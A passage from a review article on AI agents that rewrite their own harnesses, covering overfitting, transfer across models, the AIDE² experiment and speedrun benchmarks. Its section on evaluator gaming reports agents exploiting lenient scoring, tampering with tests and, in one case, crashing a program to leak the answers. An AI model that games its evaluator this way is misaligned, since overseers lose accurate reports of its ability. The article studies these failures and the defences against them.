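Training clearly helped once harness edits had stopped working. But Hebbar and colleagues report no run with training alone, so the results cannot show that combining the two is better than training by itself. The legal result of 70.1% is also not a held-out score, because the rewards during training came from running the model's programs on the test cases.

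Hebbar and colleagues argue that training gave the model knowledge that no harness edit could supply. Their claim is plausible for the graphics-processor program, where harness edits barely helped and training cut the running time by more than 90%. It is less convincing for the gene data, where the first trained version added two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative values. An agent editing the harness could have written the same two lines, although none did.

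### What the systems have in common

Shah and Kathrotia's framework divides a harness into four editable parts. One manages what the model reads and remembers, another controls when it continues or stops, a third provides its tools, and a fourth checks its work. The outer loop diagnoses failures, proposes edits, validates them, and then puts the accepted ones into use.

The systems differ most in who makes the edits, what they may edit and how the loop judges the result:

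| System | Who makes the edits | What can change | How the loop judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | The agent itself, after a diagnosis by o1 | The agent's code | Score on coding tasks |
| Meta-Harness | An outside coding agent | All the harness code | Score on development tasks |
| RHI | A separate model call | A text describing roles and workflow | A model's comparison with the last output |
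| HarnessX | Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompts, tools, memory and control code | Task scores and fixed checks |
| SIA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The harness or the base model's weights | The task's own scoring program |

The DGM is the only one of the five systems in which the improved agent makes the next edit. The other four use a separate improver that stays the same while the agent gets better. RHI has "recursive" in its name because each revision builds on the last.

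The diagnosis stage has to separate faults in the harness from limits of the base model. Shah and Kathrotia do this by comparing what the model worked out with what happened next. If the model identified the right fix but the editing tool rejected it, or the run ended before any test, the harness is at fault. If every tool worked and repeated attempts still failed on the problem itself, the loop should leave the harness alone. By this rule, a harness edit mostly recovers ability that the model already had.

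Shah and Kathrotia also compared several ways of improving a harness, starting with 142 lines of code around Gemini 3.8 Flash. They tested each method on 40 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software problems. Tokens, the units of text a model processes, determine most of the running cost.

| Method | Tasks solved (of 40) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 | 114,800 |
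| Starting harness, best of three attempts | 2 | 237,600 |
| Add written rules only | 1 | 60,500 |
| Rewrite all the code at once, without checks | 17 | 451,600 |
| Change one part at a time, with checks | 16 | 46,700 |

Written rules failed. The first was never to finish with an empty or untested solution, but on one of the two software projects in the test, the share of runs that ended this way doubled from 15% to 30%. Code that prevented the agent from stopping in this state reduced the share to zero.

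The last two methods solved almost the same number of tasks, but rewriting everything at once produced an agent that used nearly ten times as many tokens, partly because the rewrite raised the step limit from 12 to 28. The step-by-step method tested a limit of 18 and rejected it because the score on separate validation tasks fell and token use went over budget. These checks may not explain the full difference, since the step-by-step method also used 100 trial runs during its search, compared with 24 for the full rewrite. The starting harness was also weak, which left many easy improvements to find.

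### The edits that recur

Shah and Kathrotia find five kinds of edit that automated improvers arrive at again and again:

- Checks before finishing, which run the tests or inspect the solution before the agent may stop. They bring some of the largest gains, because stopping too early is one of the most common failures.
- Recovery from empty turns, for when a model uses up its reasoning allowance without taking any action.
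- Loop breakers, which count repeated failures and push the agent to try another approach.
- Persistent state, which carries the working folder, settings and useful notes from one step to the next.
- Confirmation that an action worked, such as comparing screenshots to see whether a click had any effect.

The DGM's first edit, which rejects empty solutions, is an early example of a check made before the agent finishes. Improvements to tools and to the management of what the model reads are just as common. They account for three of the DGM's six edits and are the most frequent targets in HarnessX. SIA's harness edits included a parser that turned compiler errors into usable feedback and a tool that measured running times. Hebbar and colleagues call such changes software-engineering improvements and observe that harness edits in earlier systems also rarely added reasoning about the subject.

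When loops start from the same harness and tasks but use different base models, each arrives at fixes for its own model's habits. In Shah and Kathrotia's examples, a model that explored for too long got a loop breaker, one that edited too hastily got a second agent that reviewed its changes, and a third got a shell that kept its settings between commands.

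## Do harness gains hold up on new tasks, new models and honest scoring?

A harness loop repeatedly runs the same few dozen or few hundred tasks and keeps edits that raise its score on them. Some of these edits fix faults that would cause trouble on any task, but others help only on the tasks in the set, which researchers call overfitting. The risk grows with each round, because the improver can fit its edits more closely to the same tasks.

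### What an overfitted harness looks like

In an extreme case, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026, *Harness-Delta Attribution*) used Meta-Harness to improve the harness of a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household planning tasks. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and its success rate on the search tasks rose from 0% to 100%. By then it no longer used the model. It relied instead on a table of 47 household objects and their likely locations, and on fixed recipes such as using the fridge whenever a task mentioned cooling.

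To find out how common this is, Ding and colleagues split the gains from three harness loops into parts. They first gave the original harness as much computation as the evolved one used, for example by letting it try ten times and take a majority vote. Any gain from this could be explained by computation alone. An AI agent then disabled the shortcuts it found in the evolved harness, while people checked its decisions, and the resulting drop in score measured the overfitting. A better harness could have contributed at most the rest of the gain.

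In the 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Overfitting dominated on ALFWorld and on a set of mathematics questions where one particular answer choice was often correct, but the auditors found it in only one of the five experiments on SWE-bench Verified. They may have missed some overfitting there, because two of the other four experiments produced harnesses that did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

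Held-out tasks from the same benchmark do not always reveal overfitting either. ALFWorld tasks are built from templates, so a table of likely locations also helps with tasks the loop has never run. HarnessX's largest gain was also on ALFWorld. Ding and colleagues did not test HarnessX, but their results give reason to doubt that this gain would carry over to other planning tasks.

### A loop against repeated attempts

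*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a harness loop does better than trying each task several times. It evaluates Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through the command line. The starting harness had one tool, for running shell commands. Each method could make up to five attempts per task, and the scores below are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

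| Method | Without the tests | With the tests, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Original harness, five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Original harness, each attempt revises the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

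When the agents had to judge their own work without the benchmark's tests, the evolved harness did slightly worse than the original. With the tests, the loop solved more tasks over five attempts than the original harness did in one, but fewer than the original did in five. It averaged only 69.7% on a single attempt, so most of the apparent gain came from the extra attempts.

Wang and colleagues then split the benchmark. The loop searched on 45 tasks, and they picked the harness that scored best on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. Compared with the original harness, the score rose by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same for GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini, an average change of about zero. With only 34 test tasks, each worth about three points, the experiment could have missed a modest gain. It also covers only one loop on one benchmark, where a shell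 and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

The same researchers got much better results on long computer games, where they let the agent revise its harness separately for each game. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which provide no instructions and give higher scores for using fewer actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 with one it could revise. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Both versions had a budget of 2,000 actions and started from a harness that experts had designed for such games. The agents wrote useful tools, including one that compares successive screens. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average gain was smaller, about 11%. These experiments show that a loop can adapt a harness to a problem, but they do not test whether the adapted harness helps with a different problem.

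### Gains that reached other benchmarks

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tried to make the search less prone to overfitting. Their method, developed mainly at Google Cloud AI Research, limits how many edits a candidate harness can combine, starting at three or four and falling to one. A critic model rejects edits that contain answers or other details specific to the benchmark. The selection rule also excludes a harness that uses many more tokens for a small gain. The improver gets a list of components that have stopped helping, so it can delete them.

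The researchers compared RRSI with four other loops, all using Claude Opus 4.8 and the same number of candidates. The fourth, Test-Time Harness Evolution (TTHE), normally changes a harness while the agent is in use. Every loop searched for better harnesses using 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark. They then tested the harnesses on 40 unseen Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

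| Harness | Search tasks | Unseen legal tasks | Other benchmarks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI without its limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Every method improved scores on the unseen legal tasks, and the methods differed clearly only on the other benchmarks. The contents of the harnesses help explain this difference. Meta-Harness added 730 words of instructions that largely restated Harvey LAB's grading scheme. TTHE added about 8,500 words, including 1,000 that applied only to documents with tracked changes. RRSI accepted only four edits, which made the agent reread its finished file and look for anything missing.

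A second complete RRSI search averaged 43.7 on the other benchmarks, almost the same as the first, so the result was probably not a lucky run. RRSI also raised scores on engineering problems that a simulator grades, so it did not merely learn to produce answers that a judge model scores highly. However, its harness used 55% more tokens than the original on the legal tasks, and Xia, Han and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain from evolution comes from extra computation.

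RRSI did less well when another group tested it. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several loops with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, using attempts at 100 programming tasks from one benchmark, and tested the resulting harnesses on 113 tasks from another. RRSI gained 0.3 points and Meta-Harness lost 4.1, while their own method, TransHarness, gained 3.2. A replication by a group without a competing method would be more convincing.

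TransHarness compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and writes advice that appears only in similar situations. It discards advice that would appear in nearly every run. When its developers repeated the search separately for three models, each in two harnesses, scores rose on both test benchmarks every time, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, searching on 25 tasks lowered the test score by 3.2 points, and it took all 100 tasks to raise it by 3.2 points.

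Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SoL-Pi*, used a much larger search to pursue a different goal, which was to make an agent cheaper without making it much worse. The researchers, from NVIDIA, MIT and NTU, cite Wang and colleagues' findings as a reason to keep search and testing apart. Their system explored 152 ideas for improving Pi, an existing coding harness, in 535 test environments. Four changes survived:

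- The agent can edit a file and run a command in one step.
- The harness shortens the conversation when the likely savings exceed the cost of doing so.
- It replaces large tool outputs with short excerpts after two requests, and keeps the originals available.
- A cheaper model extracts the important lines from long logs, and a fixed program checks its quotations.

On 51 EdgeBench tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used in the search, the new harness, SoL-Pi, used 49.0% fewer tokens than Pi and cost 33.2% less, but scored 42.0 compared with Pi's 44.8. These tasks were not all new, because Liu, Ye and colleagues had used 11 of them to accept or reject finished changes, though they never returned the results to the search. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, SoL-Pi cost 26.3% less than Pi but solved 15 tasks, compared with Pi's 18.

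They also report a "Performance" version that beat Pi's score by 5.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.8% with Claude Opus 5. This is weaker evidence because they chose the version for each model using scores on EdgeBench itself.

How well a gain transfers also depends on how different the new tasks are. In *VERSE* (2026), harnesses that a loop developed on Python tasks also helped with four other programming languages, but they remained specific to their original kind of work. The improver's own harness did carry over to a different kind of work.

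### Moving a harness to another model

Poetiq, a company that builds harnesses automatically, reports some of the largest gains across models. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a web essay, its harness raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro from 78.6% to 90.9%. GPT-5.5 reached 93.9% with the same harness, unchanged, and every other model Poetiq tried also improved. Poetiq ran these tests itself. The results are good evidence that the gains are not particular to one model, but they all come from one benchmark, so the harness could simply be suited to that benchmark.

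The essay also describes LIFE-HARNESS, whose developers improved a harness around a model with 4 billion parameters and then used it successfully with 17 others. Most of the failures they studied came from faults such as badly formed tool calls, which can affect any model. SoL-Pi also saved tokens with another model, Claude Opus 5. Without further changes, it used 44.7% fewer tokens than Pi and kept 94.3% of Pi's score, although its four mechanisms were used less often.

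*HarnessBank* (2026) is less favourable. It tested evolved harnesses across models and found that they were specific to a model rather than best for all of them. With the model fixed as Qwen3.6-27B, *Raven* (2026) reports that HarnessBank's loop improved held-out scores on all seven benchmarks. These findings are compatible with Poetiq's, because a harness can help a second model and still be worse for it than one built around that model.

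### Why stronger search finds more ways to cheat

Evaluator gaming differs from overfitting in that it exploits errors or gaps in the scoring rather than patterns in the tasks. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes four forms of gaming: exploiting a trained scoring model, passing visible tests without solving the problem, tampering with the software that runs the tests, and neglecting unmeasured qualities.

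In the Meta-Agent Challenge, a benchmark described in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, one agent had to build a program to solve a task it could not solve honestly. It wrote a program that crashed with the answers in its error messages, then read the answers and submitted them.

A longer search is more likely to find and exploit a flaw in its evaluator. Suppose one proposed edit in 200 exploits a flaw. A loop that tries 10 edits has about a 5% chance of finding such an edit, while a loop that tries 1,000 has about a 99% chance. If the exploit scores higher than the legitimate edits, the loop will keep it and build on it. A more capable model may need far fewer attempts, because it can read the scoring code and work out what would score well. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, strong models exploited lenient scoring four times, usually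 within a single round.

The location of a scoring flaw matters as well as the number of attempts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training a model, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompts, and shows that the flaw's location changes which behaviour each method favours. A method that makes only small changes is therefore not always the safest.

The evidence on model strength is also mixed. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes that stronger models cheat more often and more subtly. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and a version with further reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9%, but it draws no general rule about size, because models differ in their opportunities to cheat. Gaming does not always increase as a loop goes on. Srikanth and colleagues found that it declined across successive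 AIDE² agents on held-out tasks.

Scores can also mislead without any cheating. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every accepted update can raise an agent's score on a test with a time limit while its real ability falls. For example, an agent might be able to solve 20 tasks, but all too slowly to count. After a series of updates, it might be able to solve only 10, but all within the limit. Its score would rise from 0 to 10 even though the number of tasks it could solve had halved.

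### What the remedies cost

Hiding some tasks from the loop is the most common safeguard, but it leaves fewer for the search. Wang and colleagues had only 45 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks left to search on, and Xia, Han and colleagues decided that one of their engineering benchmarks, with 61 tasks, was too small to divide. Ding and colleagues found that choosing a harness by its score on separate validation tasks did not reliably prevent overfitting. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes tasks from five benchmarks in each round, so that an edit has to work in several fields, and its final tests include five benchmarks that the first stage of the search never used. This broader safeguard requires more benchmarks and more computation.

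Freezing the evaluator takes fewer resources. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a loop that restores the scoring files after every edit, cuts off network access and keeps the held-out tasks out of the agent's environment. But freezing the evaluator also prevents legitimate repairs, such as the one an AIDE² agent made to a faulty scoring script. Nor does it stop overfitting. One variant in the same work had a perfect security score on the search tasks, but none of that security carried over to other tasks.

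Reviewers can also inspect the edits. An audit after the run, like the one Ding and colleagues used, takes people's time and can remove only the shortcuts that the auditors recognise. RRSI's critic reviews edits before they are scored. In the programming experiment, it rejected only one of 38 candidates, because that edit changed a different component from the one declared, so it is hard to know how much the critic contributed there.

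Fresh tests add time and expense to every round. Checking one new version of the Infinity Machine agent took 57 minutes and cost $8.22. The new version scored 0.944 on the search tasks, up from 0.927, but cost twice as much, so the loop rejected it. Both versions scored perfectly on the held-out tasks, which were evidently too easy to show a difference. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends occasionally repeating time-limited tests with a larger budget to reveal abilities that the faster tests missed.

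### Which gains survive

The strength of the starting agent affects both the size of a gain and how easily it disappears. Xia, Wang and colleagues express the change in an agent's success rate as

Δ = (1 − p)r − pq

where p is the share of tasks that the agent solved before, r is the share of its failures that the new harness fixes, and q is the share of its successes that the new harness breaks. Suppose a harness fixes a fifth of all failures. An agent that solved 20% of tasks gains 16 points, and the new harness would have to break 80% of its successes to cancel the gain. An agent that solved 80% gains only 4 points, and breaking 5% of its successes is enough to cancel them.

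In a comparison of Meta-Harness and TransHarness, the starting agent solved 73.2% of tasks. The two methods gained about the same amount on tasks the agent had failed, 12.7 points for Meta-Harness and 13.0 for TransHarness. But Meta-Harness lost 16.8 points on tasks the agent had previously solved, while TransHarness lost 9.7. Some of these changes are due to chance, since an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time, but the methods differed mainly in how much they lost on tasks the agent could already solve.

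Cost savings have the strongest support, because SoL-Pi's held up on other tasks and with another model, though with a slightly lower score. Ability gains can also hold up, but for strong agents they are usually a few points, and the best evidence comes from searches that used many varied tasks or restricted what the loop could keep. A gain measured only on the search tasks is weak evidence of improvement on other work. A harness that suits nothing else may still be worth building when someone needs to solve only one problem, as in Wang and colleagues' games, provided that the score is honest and repeated attempts on the same budget would not have done better.

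## Has a self-improvement loop beaten a harness built by experts?

In July 2026, Weco AI announced that AIDE², its loop for rewriting an AI research agent, had produced a better agent in eight days than its engineers had in two years. Srikanth and colleagues published a full paper in September, with some figures that differ from those in the announcement. The loop's final agent was tested against the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the loop. It clearly won on one and did about as well on two. On the fourth it scored much higher, but in too few runs to be conclusive.

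### How the two loops work

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of the model that the program trains. The agent writes a new version, runs it, checks the score and repeats until its budget runs out. It can draft a new approach, debug a version that crashed, or improve one that works. The starting agent, a stripped-down form of Weco's earlier agent AIDE, always builds on the version with the highest score.

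The outer loop applies the same procedure to the agent's own code. At each step, an outer agent reads the earlier agents and their grades and rewrites the best one. The new agent works through a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design, and replaces the old one if it earns a higher grade. The main run tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Srikanth and colleagues further tested two of the resulting agents, AIDE47 and AIDE85, named after the steps that produced them.

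The outer agent was the engineers' hand-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model that did at least as well as more expensive ones within each task's fixed dollar budget. Testing a rewrite cost far more than proposing it, so Weco could afford a stronger model in the outer loop.

The hand-built agent therefore did all the rewriting in the main run, and none of the loop's discoveries changed how that agent worked. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted agent became the code that the next round edited, but in effect the hand-built agent improved a simpler, related agent until that agent outperformed it.

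Each task has a visible score and a hidden one. The inner agent sees only the visible score while it works, then submits one solution, which Weco scores on data the agent has never seen. The average of these hidden scores is the agent's grade, so an agent that only exploits quirks of the visible test should get a poor grade. About a quarter of the rewrites the loop graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores, so a loop without hidden scores could have accepted many changes that did not help.

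However, the scores are hidden only from the inner agent. The outer agent uses them to plan its next rewrite, so the loop can still overfit to them.

### The comparison with the engineers' agent

Srikanth and colleagues used these four outside benchmarks:

- ALE-Bench Lite has 10 optimization problems from programming contests.
- MLE-Bench Lite has 22 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle.
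- WeatherBench 2 supplied a single task, which was to improve the core of a physics-based weather forecasting program. The loop's own tasks included nothing similar.
- FML-Bench has 18 tasks that start from real research code.

The table gives average scores with their standard errors, which indicate how much each average would vary if Weco repeated the runs. The last column compares AIDE85 with the hand-built agent, using a t-test on the published averages and standard errors. It gives the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two agents were equally good.

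| Benchmark | Starting agent | Hand-built agent | AIDE47 | AIDE85 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench Lite (contest performance) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,511 ± 35 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | below 0.001 |
| MLE-Bench Lite (percentile, from 0 to 1) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.36 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.18 |
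| FML-Bench (improvement, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.85 |

On ALE-Bench, AIDE85 led the hand-built agent by 279 points, far more than chance could explain. But the hand-built agent was a weak baseline there. It scored no better than the stripped-down starting agent, so the engineers' two years of additions had not helped with this kind of problem.

On MLE-Bench, AIDE85 led the hand-built agent by only 0.014, which could easily be chance, and AIDE47 led by 0.022. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's article on the July announcement, presents much larger gains of 0.053 for AIDE47 (p = 0.0024) and 0.042 for AIDE85 (p = 0.0041) as part of the victory over the hand-built agent. However, these closely match the gains over the *starting* agent in the September paper, which are 0.052 and 0.044. The two p-values are therefore almost certainly evidence that the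 loop improved its own agent, not that it beat the engineers.

The WeatherBench result is harder to judge. AIDE47 and AIDE85 made the same kinds of changes to the program's numerical methods in every run and gained almost the same amount each time. The hand-built agent found a comparable solution in at most one of its three runs. The consistency of AIDE47 and AIDE85 suggests a real advantage, but three runs on a single task are too few to establish it.

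The evidence that the hand-built agent is a strong baseline comes from FML-Bench, where it scored higher than six other research agents, although the margins between the leaders were small. AIDE85 only matched the hand-built agent on this benchmark. One reason may be that FML-Bench limits steps rather than cost, so an agent that spends less per step gets no extra attempts.

### What the loop found

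AIDE85 searches differently from the starting agent. It uses a bandit policy, named after the problem of a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among several slot machines. The gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but also needs to try others that might pay more. In AIDE85, the "machines" are five styles of solution, including a conservative one, an aggressive rewrite and a simple, robust one. On 70% of steps, the agent chooses a style with a formula called UCB1. In its standard form, UCB1 picks the option with the highest value of

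x̄ + √(2 ln N / n)

where x̄ is the option's average reward, n is how often the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. Suppose that after 30 tries, one style has averaged 0.70 over 20 of them and another has averaged 0.60 over 5. Their values are 1.28 and 1.77, so the formula picks the second style, because the agent knows less about it. On the remaining steps, the agent chooses at random but favours styles that have produced high scores.

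The agent then improves the best solution in the chosen style. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution overall and continues it in a different style. This lets it change approach when one stops producing gains, without discarding its best work.

Noqta reports that Weco's team had never built anything like this policy, but a specialist in search algorithms would recognise its main ideas. UCB1 dates from 2002, and researchers were using bandit formulas to guide tree search by 2006. The exact arrangement of styles and switches may be original.

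The loop's second discovery was to shorten the prompts. The starting agent puts the code and output of every earlier attempt into each new prompt, so its prompts keep growing. AIDE85 uses a short summary instead. If at least 15% of its attempts have crashed, it also includes up to three recurring error messages as a warning. When each run has a dollar limit, shorter prompts leave more money for further attempts.

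Noqta reports a 16-fold reduction in prompt length compared with the starting agent. In the September paper, the reduction from the same baseline depends on the benchmark and grows during a run, reaching about 7-fold on MLE-Bench and 50-fold on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. The engineers had already solved much of this problem, since the starting agent's prompts were 3 to 14 times as long as the hand-built agent's by the end of a run. The hand-built agent's prompts were in turn 2.6 to 5.7 times as long as those of the loop's agents on three benchmarks, and 13 to 14 times as long on WeatherBench. So the technique was not new to the field or to Weco, but the loop applied it more aggressively.

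The loop also tried and rejected many established methods, including separate populations of solutions that occasionally exchange members, tournaments with a language model as judge, and majority votes among solutions. These rejections are weak evidence for Noqta's view that the methods work poorly on a fixed budget. Some of the rejected agents scored only 0.004 to 0.007 below the best agent, a gap that Srikanth and colleagues consider small compared with the variation between runs. Others may have failed because they were poorly implemented.

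The seven accepted changes raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average, which is not far above the noise, so luck may have helped some of them. Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which parts of AIDE85 improve its performance and which are unused leftovers from earlier steps. The agent's complexity would also make it harder to fit into a commercial product.

### Did the new agents game their evaluator less?

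Weco measured evaluator gaming on KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write faster versions of kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The loop had not used any tasks of this kind. An agent optimized a kernel for a test that timed it in isolation, and the researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network. They counted the result as gaming if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in the training program or lost over half of its speedup there.

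| Agent | July announcement | September paper |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 63% | 55% |
| AIDE47 | not given by Noqta | 39% |
| AIDE85 | 34% | 32% |
| Hand-built agent | 42% | 39% |

Both sets of figures rank the agents in the same order. The September rates come from 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so AIDE85 gamed about 12 and the hand-built agent about 15, a difference that chance could easily produce. The drop from the starting agent's 21 is better evidence of a real change.

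The measure of "gaming" also includes kernels that an agent tuned too closely to the speed test without trying to cheat. And because a kernel counts only if it is faster in isolation, an agent that achieved no speedups would show no gaming.

Noqta credits the decline to a three-layer defence that the loop built without being told to. The first layer is a reminder, in every request for code, that hidden data will decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalize. The second asks the model to try again when it returns fewer than 40 characters of code. The third penalizes scores far from the median of the top candidates, to avoid picking a solution that scored high by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the benchmark runs, this penalty never changed which solution the agent chose.

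The reminder is the most plausible cause of the decline, but the paper does not identify which rewrites were responsible. Removing one guard at a time would help identify them. None of the guards was a new kind of idea. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first edit also rejected empty solutions, and decision analysts had described the problem of lucky high scores by 2006. More interestingly, the loop added these guards while selecting only for higher hidden scores. An agent that submits misleading solutions scores lower on hidden data, so this selection tends to favour more careful agents.

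AIDE85 also contains the repair to the faulty scoring script, which was an ordinary bug fix.

### The improved agent as improver

The ignition test examined whether the loop's agents were better at improving agents, which the main run did not test. AIDE47 ran the outer loop in one set of 50-step runs, and the hand-built agent ran it in the other. In both sets, the outer-loop agent started by rewriting AIDE47.

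Both agents' runs finished with an average grade of about 0.78. AIDE47's average approached that level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the hand-built agent, but the runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to claim that AIDE47 is faster.

The two agents tied at the end, but one may still be the better improver. The main run had also finished close to 0.78, so the selection tasks may leave little room for further gains with this model and budget. Even a much better improver would then reach about the same grade, only sooner. The researchers also did not test the agents from these runs on outside benchmarks, which might have shown a difference. Still, an agent from the loop did the job about as well as the experts' agent.

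Noqta describes the levels Weco uses to rank self-improving systems. Level 1, "Net Positive", requires a series of improvements that carry over to new tasks and beat a fair human baseline on a fixed budget. Level 2, "Ignition", requires the improved agent to be a better improver than its predecessor. Weco claims only Level 1 for AIDE². The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), adds that Level 3 is also unproven.

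The result reaches only Level 1 because AIDE47 did not measurably outperform the hand-built agent in the outer loop. Weco said it was "not near an intelligence explosion with the current system", according to Noqta. Even Level 1 depends on how one reads "beat a fair human baseline", because the only clear win was on ALE-Bench, where the human baseline was weak.

### Weco's baseline, the small model and replication

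Weco built the baseline, designed the loop, chose the selection tasks and ran the tests. Weco's product also uses AIDE's search method, according to its documentation. This gives the company a reason to keep its own agent strong, and the FML-Bench scores support the claim that it did. But Weco also had a reason to want the loop to win, because it sells automated research and a loop that outperforms Weco's own engineers is good publicity.

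The two agents' different purposes probably matter more than any deliberate bias. The loop selected its agents for short, cheap runs with Gemini 3 Flash, and the tests on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench used the same model with a limit of $5 per run. The engineers' commercial agent presumably had to suit many models and budgets. A few weeks of tuning that agent for $5 runs might have closed some of the gap on ALE-Bench.

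A better harness might matter less when the model inside it is stronger. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by running the starting agent and AIDE85 with Gemini 3 Flash and two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, at $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, AIDE85 did better than the starting agent with all three models. Gemini 3 Flash with AIDE85 scored 1,858, while the much stronger Fable 5 with the starting agent scored 1,796. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and with Fable 5 the two agents' scores were within one standard error of each other.

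So the loop's gains extend beyond a small model, at least on contest problems. But some of the advantage comes from a defect in the starting agent. In 48 of its ALE-Bench runs at the larger budget, its prompts grew longer than the model could read, and the runs ended early. The hand-built agent never had this problem in the benchmark tests.

The experiment with stronger models also did not include the hand-built agent. Only two outside benchmarks compared that agent with AIDE85 on larger models, WeatherBench (with Gemini 3.1 Pro) and FML-Bench (with GPT-5.4). WeatherBench showed an uncertain lead and FML-Bench a tie, so there is no clear evidence yet that the loop's harness beats the experts' harness when both use a strong model.

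No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. For example, *Harness-S*, a November 2026 paper on training agents, cites AIDE² only as related work. Weco's two other complete runs also raised the agent's grade on the selection tasks, but only agents from the main run were tested on outside benchmarks, so it is unclear how often the loop would produce an agent as good as AIDE85. Finding out would require several more runs and a full set of outside tests for each final agent.

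## When agents compete against human records, what do they find?

Weco built the agent that its loop had to beat, so nobody can be sure how strong that baseline was. In a public speedrun, the baseline comes from outsiders who spent months trying to beat one another's records. The goal is fixed, the score is precise, and anyone can inspect the code behind each record.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a language model on eight H100 graphics processors until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. They may change almost anything else about the training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 is equivalent to guessing among about 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27). METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup.

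The early records were easier to set than the later ones. Only one of the first 20, the Muon optimizer, was a new invention, and the others applied published research. From January 2025 on, a third of the records introduced new ideas. An agent that starts from recent code therefore competes with people who have already used many of the published ideas that were easy to adopt.

Developers later used Muon, one of the contest's discoveries, to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But many tricks that help a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger. The contest's public history is also a drawback, because the model behind an agent may have learned the winning code during training.

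### The 2025 benchmark

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and tried to match the speed of the next. Its score was the share of the human speedup that it recovered:

share = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new human time)

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, its share would be 50%.

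The researchers tested four models with five search methods, in 6,840 runs that lasted about ten hours each. Without hints, no model and method together recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The researchers then told the agents what the next record had changed, using pseudocode, a description in ordinary language, a short paper, or a combination of these. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three hints.

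The agents had trouble implementing ideas as well as finding them. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote broken code. One record used FlexAttention, a software library that may have been too new to be in the models' training data. Giving o3-mini the documentation for FlexAttention lowered the model's share on that task from 10% to 6%.

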